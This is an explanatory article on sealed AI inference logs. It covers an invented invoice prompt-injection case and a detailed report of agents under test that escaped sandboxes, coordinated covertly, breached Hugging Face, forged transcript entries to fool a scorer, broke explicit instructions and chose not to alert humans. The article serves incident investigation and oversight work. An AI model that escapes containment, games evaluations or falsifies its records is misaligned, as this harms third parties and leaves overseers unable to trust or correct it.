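# Escrowed inference logs for investigating AI incidents

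## What an escrowed inference log is

An escrowed inference log is a sealed record of an AI model's inputs and outputs and, in some proposals, its intermediate computations. The company that runs the model stores the log but cannot read it alone. Outside parties hold the key and release it only under legal process after an incident. The word "escrow" comes from property law, where a neutral party holds a deed or money until the buyer and seller have both done what they agreed to do.

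Many companies now let AI systems send email, write software and move money. When one of these systems does harm, much of the evidence is text that the companies involved may delete within about a month or never store. Escrowed inference logs are sealed records of this text that nobody reads unless the law requires it. The question is whether companies that deploy AI should keep such logs, and if so, for which uses and for how long.

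### How a model runs, and what a log can capture

Inference means running a model after it has been trained. Software splits the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers. The model passes those numbers through many layers of arithmetic to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A one-page answer takes several hundred repetitions.

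A model's internal states, also called activations, are the numbers it computes between input and output. They normally disappear soon after use. OpenAI, for instance, may cache some of them to avoid reprocessing a repeated prompt, but keeps them for no more than 24 hours. Unless somebody saved the internal states, an investigator who wants them months later must try replay, which means running the same model again on the recorded inputs.

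Many current models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. The chain of thought is the part of a log that a person can follow most easily, but it is not a transcript of the computation. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) caution in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that the written reasoning does not always match what led to the output.

A model only produces text. It becomes an agent when a company connects it to software, called scaffolding, that treats some of that text as commands. One such command is a tool call, which names a tool, such as a payment function, and gives the details it needs, such as an account number and an amount. The scaffolding carries out the call and adds the result to the model's next input. A full log of an agent therefore covers more than a conversation. Ezell and colleagues would include the company's standing instructions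 to the model, the user's requests, any web pages or files the model read, the chain of thought, the actions, and the scaffolding's own records, all with times and identifiers.

The developer that trains the model or the deployer that runs it in a product or process might keep that log. One company can be both, but deployers often run the model by sending requests to the developer's computers through an API, an interface that lets one company's software call another's.

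### The invoice

In an invented example, a payments firm uses an AI agent to pay suppliers, and the agent runs on a model accessed through a developer's API. On 3 March the agent opens an invoice for $84,000. The file includes a line of white text on a white background, which nobody sees on the screen but the software extracts with everything else. The hidden line contains a new bank account for the supplier and an instruction to skip the usual confirmation call. The agent sends the money to that account. On 20 April the supplier writes to ask why it hasn't been paid.

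Security researchers use the term "prompt injection" for hiding instructions in material that an AI system will process. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, lists defences against prompt injection among its priorities for AI agents.

Researchers reported a real flaw of the same type, EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, and Microsoft fixed it. The flaw meant that an email with hidden instructions could lead Copilot to reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Ezell and colleagues could reconstruct from the public advisories what the attack did, but not why the model complied. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from a user's request, or it may have identified them and complied anyway. These faults need different fixes, and Ezell and colleagues argue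 that investigators would need the email as the system took it in, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the chain of thought to determine which one occurred.

The invoice case would have the same gap. The firm could blame the model, the developer could blame the firm for letting an agent pay without a second check, and either could suspect an employee of typing in the account number. The invoice is probably still in someone's inbox, but it shows only what the agent could have read, not what the model received and did next.

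An escrowed log would deal with the case in six steps.

1. Record. As the agent works, the firm's software saves the invoice text exactly as the model received it, the standing instructions, the chain of thought, the payment call and the bank's reply, with the model version and the time.
2. Protect. The software computes a fingerprint of each entry, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters so much as a comma. It also works each fingerprint into the next one. An employee who later removes an embarrassing line breaks the chain from that point on.
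3. Encrypt. The software scrambles the entries. Some encryption uses one key to lock and a different key to unlock, so the firm can go on adding entries that it has no means of reading back.
4. Hold. Custodians keep the unlocking key. In a threshold scheme they each have only a share of it: a regulator, an auditor and a law firm might hold one apiece, with any two needed to open anything. A single hacked or dishonest custodian then gets nowhere.
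5. Open. The supplier sues, or the police investigate, and a judge orders the release of the entries for 3 March. The custodians check the order and unlock those entries and no others, which they can do only if the firm used separate keys for separate days or jobs.
6. Use. Investigators look for the hidden line and for what the model wrote after taking it in. Rules set beforehand decide what else may happen to the contents, such as whether an insurer gets a copy or the developer may train on them.

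A fault early in this sequence can make the rest pointless. If the log left out the invoice text, for example, even excellent custody of it won't help the supplier.

### Readable logs, sealed logs and fingerprints

People use phrases like "secure log" for things that differ a good deal in who can read them.

An ordinary log is one that the company can read, however strict its rules about doing so. Anthropic's rules are fairly strict. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* states that no employee can read retained conversations by default, that only a small group of approved reviewers can open them (when an automated system has flagged something, for example), and that a tamper-proof record captures every access. But this is still an ordinary log, because Anthropic operates the system that grants access.

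A sealed log is one that the company cannot read alone. The closest arrangement in OpenAI's current terms is Private Retention with Private Safety Processing. For certain models and customers, OpenAI keeps encrypted logs on its own infrastructure and excludes them from human review "unless required by applicable law". An escrow scheme would use similar wording, but its purpose would be different. Automated systems still examine the material for misuse, and OpenAI says it may retain flagged content plus a sample of requests, so an invoice that the filters did not flag might be missing.

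A published fingerprint is only the short string from step two, placed somewhere the company cannot change it. Outsiders can't learn anything about the log's contents from it, provided the software mixes in random data first. Otherwise, anyone could test guesses against it. If the log is later disclosed, outsiders can use the fingerprint to check that it is the same log, but they can't use it to recover a log the company has deleted. Some products combine a fingerprint chain with a readable log. For example, *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source audit trail for AI agents that the vendor runs but cannot edit, and that the customer can verify.

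### What providers keep today

AI companies' current logs are mostly ordinary and readable, and they aren't kept for long. For business customers, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives the retention periods, and its *Covered Models* gives those for its most capable models. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* give the consumer terms.

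| Service | Normal retention of prompts and answers | Grounds for keeping them longer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | Legal duty; protecting OpenAI's services or other people from harm |
| Claude API, most models | Up to 30 days | Legal duty; enforcing the usage policy |
| Claude Fable and Mythos models, versions 5 to 5.2 | At least 30 days | Legal duty; a safety investigation |
| ChatGPT, saved chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Legal or security duty |
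| ChatGPT, temporary chats | Up to 30 days | The user chooses to save the chat |
| Claude consumer plans | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Legal duty; disputes; up to two years if automated systems flag a violation |

Anthropic's main retention periods have barely changed since 2025, when Ezell and colleagues reported 30 days by default and up to two years for violations. When Anthropic's filters flag a consumer's chat, Anthropic may keep the text for two years and the filters' scores for seven, so the scores can remain for five years after the text is deleted. Consumers who allow training on their chats agree to storage for up to five years, in a form that Anthropic has separated from their identity.

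For the Fable and Mythos models, 30 days has also changed from the maximum retention period to the minimum. Anthropic made this change to detect attacks that show up only across many requests, such as when somebody submits hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. A system that discards each request immediately would miss them. The company therefore keeps these logs for machines to read, which is nearly the opposite of sealing them for a court.

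Many business customers want no log. Under zero data retention, the provider does not store prompts and answers after processing them, but there are exceptions. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company still keeps images that its filters flag as possible child sexual abuse material, which it must report by law. Anthropic keeps files uploaded through a separate file service until the customer deletes them.

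When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it refused zero retention for both. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms objected that they could not use the models on those terms, and that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use. In August OpenAI previewed a system that looks for misuse across related requests while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure. Anthropic followed within weeks with a similar design, described in its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that by 23 November enterprise customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers. Eligible customers can also have zero retention for a limited time while they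 move to the new arrangement.

These newer designs seal the log against the AI provider but not against the customer, who holds the storage and can hold the keys. In the invoice case, the customer is the payments firm, which perhaps has the most to lose from what the log contains. This arrangement is right for a bank worried about its secrets, but it means the supplier looking for its $84,000 has to ask the payments firm for the firm's own records.

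Under the standard API terms, the developer would delete its copy by 2 April, 18 days before the supplier wrote. With zero retention, it would never have had a copy. Some companies run openly available models themselves, in which case any log is the deployer's own. Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, connects this trend to companies' wish for guaranteed control of their data.

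### Subpoenas, court orders and warrants

"Under legal process" covers demands of very different strength. In the United States, a subpoena, which is a formal demand for documents or testimony, is the easiest to obtain. A lawyer in a civil suit can usually issue one without asking a judge first, and grand juries and many government agencies can also issue them. The recipient may ask a court to narrow or cancel the subpoena.

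To issue a court order, a judge must find that the request meets a legal test, which varies. For some electronic records, federal law requires investigators to give specific facts showing that the material is relevant to a criminal case. The standard for a search warrant is higher. Investigators must swear to facts that give probable cause to expect evidence of a crime, and the warrant must describe what they may search and seize.

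The supplier's lawyer would probably begin with a subpoena, and the police might seek a warrant. The log is much less securely sealed if the custodians open it for any subpoena than if they wait for a judge's order. A company can also receive a preservation demand, which is an instruction to stop deleting records but not to hand any over. One sent on 20 April would reach the developer too late.

### The case for and the case against

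Supporters are concerned that investigators may lack evidence. California, New York and Illinois now require developers of the most advanced models to report certain safety incidents, but LaRoche (2026) observes in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that these laws don't specify what evidence the developers must keep. Murdick and Vogel (2025), in *AI needs the equivalent of the ‘black box’ in aviation*, want a flight recorder for AI. Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies store complete logs by default for an initial period, and for longer where an agent helps with financial decisions or can make purchases from a user's account, which would cover the payments firm. Their proposal doesn't require the logs to be sealed. Steve Tidwell, a corporate security director, proposes an encrypted log on storage that nobody can overwrite, open only to formal investigations and regulatory audits.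 His proposal, in ASIS International's *How to Set-Up Your Reasoning Forensics Black Box*, is closer to escrow. Supporters think the seal makes long storage tolerable because it stops the company's staff from reading the logs in the meantime.

Opponents object to storing the records at all, even sealed. Once a record exists, somebody can demand it, steal it or find a new use for it. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) warns that people tell chatbots about their health and legal troubles in the belief that nobody else will see. OpenAI raised privacy objections when The New York Times sought to have it preserve users' chats. Regulated firms add that holding the data may breach their duties of confidentiality. Security specialists argue that a spare key is a target for attackers whoever holds it, an objection that dates back to the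 US government's failed key escrow plans of the 1990s. Extensive logging also costs money and is hard to reconcile with the data protection principle that organisations should collect no more data than they need. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for AI agents, describes this trade-off as not yet investigated in depth.

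## What stored records showed about the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had stored what the agents wrote and did, and it let three outside researchers read a large part of this record. This is the best-documented AI incident so far, so it is a fair test of how useful logs are. Nobody had sealed these logs, so the case doesn't show whether escrow is a good way to keep them.

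### From the first note to the alert

The test was ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can exploit specified weaknesses in software. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a computing environment that OpenAI had tried to cut off from the internet and from other agents. But the sandboxes shared one service, an internal store of software packages called Artifactory, and agents began leaving each other notes on it.

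According to OpenAI, an agent first wrote a file there on 20 April, and the first message, a request for a missing file, followed on 12 May. Staff had several chances to recognise what was happening. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run, but they advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked the package store offline. Responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the store. The responders then rebuilt it and let the tests resume on 7 July.

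A new message board appeared the next day. Agents reached the internet, found Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed there, and got into parts of the company's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI began to find out that its own agents were responsible only after another alert on 19 July, and it said so publicly on 21 July.

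Both companies' records helped make the connection. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response and had come across the name of OpenAI's server.

All three alerts came from tools that watch networks, servers and accounts. Meanwhile, the agents were writing fairly openly about what they were doing, in transcripts that OpenAI was storing. OpenAI says the chain-of-thought monitoring it runs now would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. If no person or program reads an escrowed log, it can help explain a breach afterwards but can't stop one.

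### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August 2026, the same day as OpenAI's own report.

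The researchers had two main sources. The first was a copy of the message board, with about 1.2 million entries. Most entries were fragments of files, and together the entries made up more than 70,000 separate messages and files. The second was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each containing the actions and raw chain of thought from one agent's run. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words). The researchers also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

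OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, though nearly everything the three read dated from 7 July or later. They agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models were involved?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What happened, and in what order?
4. How did the agents reason, and how did that change?
5. Did they try to conceal what they did?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the design of the test contribute?

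OpenAI added the last question. The scope excluded how training had produced the behaviour, the wider pattern of incidents, the effectiveness of the safeguards and OpenAI's handling of the affair.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the chain of thought, compared with over a hundred in the private report, so the researchers had to paraphrase others. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions marked in the text.

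They took no fee, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models to read the material, which they valued at about $400,000. That is roughly $300 per transcript, which also covers reading the message board.

### What the transcripts added

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents breached Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how to fool an automated scorer. OpenAI describes the breach as an attempt to cheat by finding the test's solutions, but within hours of starting the message board, agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task. They had also read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not reached its answer in the intended way. OpenAI wasn't running that check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed.

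Server records probably could not have revealed this. The chain of thought pointed to a different goal from the one given in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That article, which drew on Hugging Face's forensic analysis, cited roughly 17,600 automated actions and gave the goal as stealing test solutions, which was a sensible reading of the actions.

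There is decent but not conclusive evidence that the agents were mainly interested in the scorer. An AI model tagged the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and could give each agent several motives. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them and an interest in solutions or other agents' runs in 89. When asked to pick one main motive for each agent, the model chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or other runs for about 30. The researchers had no time to check these tags carefully and thought the two motives often blurred together. As Ezell and colleagues warned, written reasoning also does not always match what led to an action.

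Other findings are firmer. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 joined the attack. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task but continued it anyway. A search of every transcript found between three and six agents that considered telling a human. None did, so only a record of their reasoning could show that they had considered it.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had not published the prompt it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues partly filled this gap by reporting that the instructions clearly told each agent to use only the specified weakness and said it would fail if it took another route. The agents therefore broke a rule they had been given. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, wrote that OpenAI's report had left the most important questions largely unanswered. In *METR and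 Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz found the outsiders' report far more revealing.

OpenAI used its archive to investigate where the behaviour had come from, which the outsiders could not do and which required more than records of the breach itself. It reviewed chains of thought from millions of past training and evaluation runs. It found that agents' out-of-bounds probing of their surroundings had become more common over the course of one training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had sometimes rewarded this probing.

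### False entries in the record

The agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts, so many looked for ways to doctor them. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. In one, an agent runs a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded result is "SPOOFTEST". All the false entries they found were small, obvious experiments like this one. They saw no agent succeed in rewriting an earlier part of its transcript, but they can't rule out forgeries too good for them to detect.

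OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". This is hard to reconcile with the false results in transcripts that OpenAI supplied. Its monitors may read a different copy of the logs, or the statement may refer to other tampering attempts, such as those during training. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so they had no chance to raise the point.

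The agents' chain of thought helped expose faked results. Agents made little effort to disguise their reasoning, and one that had just falsified a result might then write that the trick had worked. Transcripts also recorded the steps an agent took to set up a fake. A log of only commands and results would have been much easier to corrupt. Encryption and outside custodians don't help against faked results, because the entry is already false when the software seals it. Proving that a log is unaltered therefore depends partly on keeping the recording software out of an agent's reach.

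### A locked model and a late dataset

About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model. OpenAI shut the model down and encrypted it after the incident, and told the researchers that its own research staff had no access either. This is easy to defend as a way to contain a dangerous model, but it also prevented the researchers from rerunning the agents under different conditions. They could read what an agent wrote before it joined the attack, but they couldn't test whether it would still have joined without the message board, for example, or with a solvable task. OpenAI encrypted the model rather than deleting it, so a later inquiry could in principle run those experiments.

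On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more, and the full message board late on the last day. OpenAI had picked these transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion. The researchers suspected that a lot was missing, so they took a sample of messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. OpenAI repeated this check on a larger scale and found that the set held only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, it ran a simpler and broader search for any agent that had accessed the main board. This produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set.

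Coverage was then much better. The researchers' software traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that posted them, and found no author for only one. The researchers estimate that they had a little over 90% of the activity on the board. Much of the rest was missing because the system lost the recent part of an agent's transcript when it reset the agent to an earlier state. They could measure the gap only because two systems had recorded the same events separately. If they had had only the first 285 transcripts and nothing to compare them with, they might well have mistaken 30% of what happened for most of it.

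The researchers originally planned to spend two days on site. They did not learn that agents had managed to falsify results, or piece together how the agents' group projects had developed, until the third visit.

The transcripts also gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct all of them in the time available. The researchers therefore estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the current time. When they tested this method on known times, the typical error was about 12 seconds and the worst was about nine hours.

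### AI models as readers

There was too much material for three people to read in six days, or even six months, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, some of which they didn't have time to read. They also needed special access from OpenAI, whose safety filters initially interfered with work on material about hacking. OpenAI removed those filters for them and raised their speed limit tenfold between the first visit and the last.

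Sol was not a good investigator. It missed a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and it invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The first search for deception did not find the falsified results. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description, and Sol's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers had Sol review the case again, it suggested that its first review might have been too harsh. The researchers think a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes.

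A more basic problem was that Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident, so the researchers were relying on a model that was itself under investigation to read the evidence. They noticed no lies from Sol but are not confident that they would have. Perrigo (2026) pointed out the same weakness in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*. Another company's model could read a sample as a check, but if the log is confidential, this would give one more party access to its contents.

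Still, the researchers say that an inquiry like this would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI. It probably makes sense to use a model's summary to find the relevant passage, then have a person read it. That requires the original text, which is a good reason to keep full transcripts and not just automated summaries.

### Objections to the inquiry's independence

Some critics say this was not an independent investigation. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed on the questions and could strike out text. The researchers also depend on its goodwill for free model use and any future invitation. The critics want outside investigators to have access like that of US air accident investigators, required by law if companies won't grant it.

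Wijk and colleagues concede part of this. They write that they knew they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected judgement calls in the drafting, though they stand by their conclusions. In OpenAI's favour, the company twice invited them back to address gaps they had pointed out, and they published an account of the agents' motive that differs from OpenAI's. The limits on scope seem more serious than the redactions. The published text marks most of the important cuts, but nobody can tell what the researchers would have found if they had been allowed to examine the excluded weeks and questions.

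With an escrowed log, a court could order access to the transcripts without the company's consent. This would meet one of METR's requirements for a full investigation. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside investigators to be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour, see complete transcripts or the agents' environments, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. For an even more thorough investigation, they would retrain models with parts of the data removed and see what changed. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early ones to establish the basic facts.

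### From internal tests to customer traffic

The Decoder, citing METR, reports that Anthropic's agents also escaped sandboxes to cheat on tasks. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed its stored transcripts and found incidents dating from April.

Delays like that are a problem for anyone who deletes logs after 30 days. In OpenAI's case, 68 days passed between the first message on the board and the alert of 19 July. Under the usual 30-day limit for business customers, the record of that message would have been deleted by mid-June. The transcripts of the breach itself would have been deleted between 6 and 12 August, before the researchers' third visit, unless someone had ordered a hold.

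But both companies were examining transcripts of their own models taking the companies' own tests. No customer had typed anything into them, so keeping them for months didn't compromise any customer's privacy. Keeping them was still risky, because agents had posted Hugging Face credentials and private database records on the message board, and anyone with a copy of the board had those too. Logs of customers' agents would hold far more such material, and it would belong to people who had no part in the incident.

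Searching customer traffic would also be harder. OpenAI could search all its test runs for mentions of the message board because all the runs belonged to it. Customer traffic belongs to many companies. If each had a sealed log, and custodians released only the entries named in a court order, nobody could run that kind of search. OpenAI's first, narrow selection missed about 70% of the activity. Escrow protects privacy mainly by opening only the relevant entries, and this works badly when investigators don't yet know which entries are relevant.

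The payments firm's case is much easier. It involves one agent, one payment and a known date, so a person could probably read the log in an afternoon, and the $400,000 bill isn't relevant. The supplier would want to know why the agent acted as it did when its actions alone fit more than one explanation, and the Hugging Face transcripts helped to answer the same sort of question. So the lesson seems to apply to customers' agents that can move money or change systems, at least where investigators can identify the run they need. It is a much weaker guide to ordinary chat, where there are usually no actions to explain and a lot more of the text is personal.

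## What must be recorded to reconstruct a model's behaviour

The payments firm's log must contain enough for investigators to tell whether the model followed the hidden instruction in the invoice, an employee typed the wrong account, or the firm's software lost the rule about confirmation calls.

### Three types of cause

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of an agent's failure into three types. System factors are properties the agent has before anyone gives it a task, such as its training, standing instructions and scaffolding. Contextual factors come from the task itself, such as an unclear request, a broken tool or a web page with malicious text. Cognitive errors are mistakes in how the agent handles its inputs, and they can occur in observation, understanding, decision-making or action. The approach comes from the study of human error in fields like aviation. Ezell and colleagues use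 "cognitive" to describe visible mistakes and don't assume that a model thinks as a person does.

One incident can have causes of all three types. In the invoice case, the white text is a contextual factor, and scaffolding that passed it on unfiltered is a system factor. The cognitive error could be any of four kinds. The agent may have failed to notice that the account differed from the one on file (observation), mistaken the white text for an instruction from the firm (understanding), recognised the text as suspicious and paid anyway (decision-making), or chosen the right account but entered the wrong one (action).

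Ezell and colleagues also match each kind of record to the causes it can help test. The table applies their scheme to the invoice.

| Field | Question it can help answer | Type of cause |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt (the firm's standing instructions) | Did the firm tell the agent to confirm new bank details? | System |
| User input | Did an employee supply the account number or ask to skip the call? | Contextual |
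| Retrieved content | Did the hidden line reach the model? | Contextual |
| Chain of thought | Did the model write anything about the hidden line? | All three |
| Output and tool calls | Did the model produce the new account number, or did something change it later? | All three |
| Tool results | Did the agent attempt the confirmation call and get an error? | Contextual |
| Scaffolding logs | Did a filter scan the invoice, and did the software pass on the firm's rules? | System |
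| Model version | Did the agent start skipping calls after an update? | All three, mostly through replay |
| Random seed and settings | Can investigators reproduce the output? | All three, mostly through replay |

The random seed is the number from which the software generates its random choices between tokens. The settings include the temperature, which controls how often the software picks a token other than the most probable one.

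Besides times and identifiers, the log should contain the model's input as the scaffolding assembled it, not just the separate parts. In a long job, scaffolding may shorten or summarise earlier text to make room. The confirmation rule could therefore be in the firm's instructions but missing from the model's input on 3 March.

If an agent keeps notes between jobs, an attacker could plant the new account number in them weeks before the invoice arrives. A log of 3 March alone would then show only that the agent paid the account it had on file. *Beyond Predictable Paths*, which draws on 23 experts, recommends recording what an agent reads from and writes to its memory. The log needs a full copy of anything the agent can change, but a version number is enough for outside data it can't change, provided someone keeps the old versions.

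The same paper proposes recording whose identity and permissions the agent used for each tool call, and tracking the tools' authentication tokens, which work like passwords. An identifier for each token would probably work just as well without putting usable credentials in the log.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) proposes also preserving the organisational context: changes to the system after launch, the safeguards in place, and who approved what. If a manager removed the second check on payments a month before an incident, that may matter more than anything the model wrote. An inference log won't record that decision, so investigators also need the firm's approval records.

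### Who can get at the evidence

No single company has all these fields, so a complete log would need records from both the payments firm and the developer. The payments firm has the scaffolding logs and the tool results. The developer has the exact weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), the hardware details and often the seed. Some developers give API customers only a summary of the chain of thought, in which case the firm can't log the original.

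*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) classifies investigations by what the investigator can access. White-box access includes the model's weights, its training data and the records of how the developer built it. Grey-box access covers the deployed system's prompts, logs and tool records, but not the model itself. Black-box access covers only inputs, outputs and other behaviour visible from outside.

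Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate how access affects an investigation with an invented financial advice firm, whose AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. The developer, with white-box access, traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm, with grey-box access, can show that a suspicious document in its database doesn't reproduce the behaviour on its own, which supports a medium-confidence finding. The regulator can show harmful behaviour from outside but can't tell whether the fault lies in the model or its inputs, and by then the developer has updated the model. They haven't tested their process on a set of real investigations, so these confidence levels are a reasonable guess at how such a case would go.

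The supplier in the invoice case starts with even less information than the regulator, knowing only that a payment is missing. Opening the escrow log would give the supplier grey-box access, which is probably enough to establish whether the hidden line reached the model and what the agent did next. To find out whether the developer's training made the model unusually easy to trick, the supplier would have to make a separate demand to the developer for white-box access.

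Dehghantanha and Homayoun also rank evidence by how quickly it disappears. Internal states in the chips' memory disappear first, then the assembled input, and the training data lasts longest. Investigators can often get the short-lived evidence only if someone set up recording in advance. The long-lasting evidence usually stays with the developer, and the firm that first notices the harm may have neither kind.

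### The size of internal states

A complete record of internal states would be enormous. Take a model with 80 layers that represents each token as a list of 8,192 numbers, with two bytes per number. Meta's Llama 3.1-70B has these dimensions. Saving one list per layer takes

80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes,

or about 1.3 MB for every token. The token itself is an entry number in a vocabulary list and fits in 4 bytes. A run of 100,000 tokens would need about 131 GB for the internal states and 0.4 MB for the text, a difference of more than 300,000 times. Even this is a low estimate, because each layer computes several other lists along the way.

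*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) reports that saving only the last layer's output for 100,000 requests of 4,096 tokens each would take 6.7 terabytes with the same Llama model. Saving the output of all 80 layers would take about 540 terabytes.

One compromise is to save internal states only at important moments. *The Flight Recorder for AI Agents*, an undated essay, proposes a recorder that normally keeps brief summaries and switches to full capture when a safety check detects something suspicious. This could work when an agent's behaviour triggers the check, but the invoice payment probably looked routine at the time, so the recorder would have kept only a summary.

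### Replay and its three conditions

Replay avoids the storage problem by recomputing the internal states when investigators need them. Investigators feed the whole recorded text, including the model's original answer, back into the model and save what it computes at each token. The model generates no new text, so it can't produce a different answer. This is also faster than the original run because the computer can process many tokens at once. Investigators can instead give the model only the recorded input and let it write a new answer, to find out what else it might have done.

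Either way, somebody must have preserved the weights. At two bytes each, Llama's 70 billion weights take up 140 GB, about the same as the internal states from a single 100,000-token run, and one copy serves for every run of that version. Storage is therefore a minor obstacle. Access is harder, as it was in the Hugging Face inquiry, where OpenAI's research model was locked away. Developers also update and retire models, sometimes without telling customers, so a product name in the log may not identify the model that ran. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, dated link between a particular behaviour and the exact model and configuration that produced it.

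The recorded inputs must also be complete. Web pages and bank balances change, so investigators need to feed in the recorded tool results instead of calling the tools again. A missing document could change everything the model computes after the point where it should have appeared.

The last condition is that the computation is reproducible, and this one often fails in ordinary use.

### Why the same input can give different outputs

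A model can give different outputs for the same input because the software chooses randomly between tokens. Setting the temperature to zero removes this randomness, since the software then always picks the most probable token, but the outputs can still differ. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a test in which the company sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the next token, 992 answers said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

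The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 after each addition and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds up to 101.

Providers process many customers' requests together in batches, and the size of a batch depends on how busy the server is. The software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the rounding. Usually this doesn't change the text, but when two tokens are almost equally probable it can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then follows from that token. The payment agent's exact words on 3 March could therefore depend partly on how busy the server was.

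Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the fix raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. Other estimates of the slowdown vary widely. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request needing reproducible output could slow down the other requests in the same batch, cutting total output by 56%. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, says the overhead in its V4 model is minimal.

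Software modes meant to make a model's results reproducible can still produce mismatches. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested these modes in vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running models. Most configurations gave exactly matching results with Llama 3.1-8B, but all four tested with Gemma3-4B had mismatches in every test. Qin, Du and colleagues then built a system whose results matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. They counted a single differing bit as a mismatch, even if it would never change a word.

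An escrow scheme may not need the fix at all. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, got identical results from unmodified software by recording five things:

1. the type of chip
2. the exact weights, in the number format used
3. the way the provider divided the work between chips
4. the software versions
5. the batch size at each step

To reproduce the choice of tokens, investigators would also need the seed and settings. Cankaya found exceptions in some software for compressed models, where the order of addition depends on which processor finishes first. In the other cases, the batch size affected the results, but the content of other people's requests never did. Some servers would also have to record the lengths of those requests, but not their text. A developer could therefore keep its share of the replay data even for customers with zero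 data retention, since none of it is text that anyone typed.

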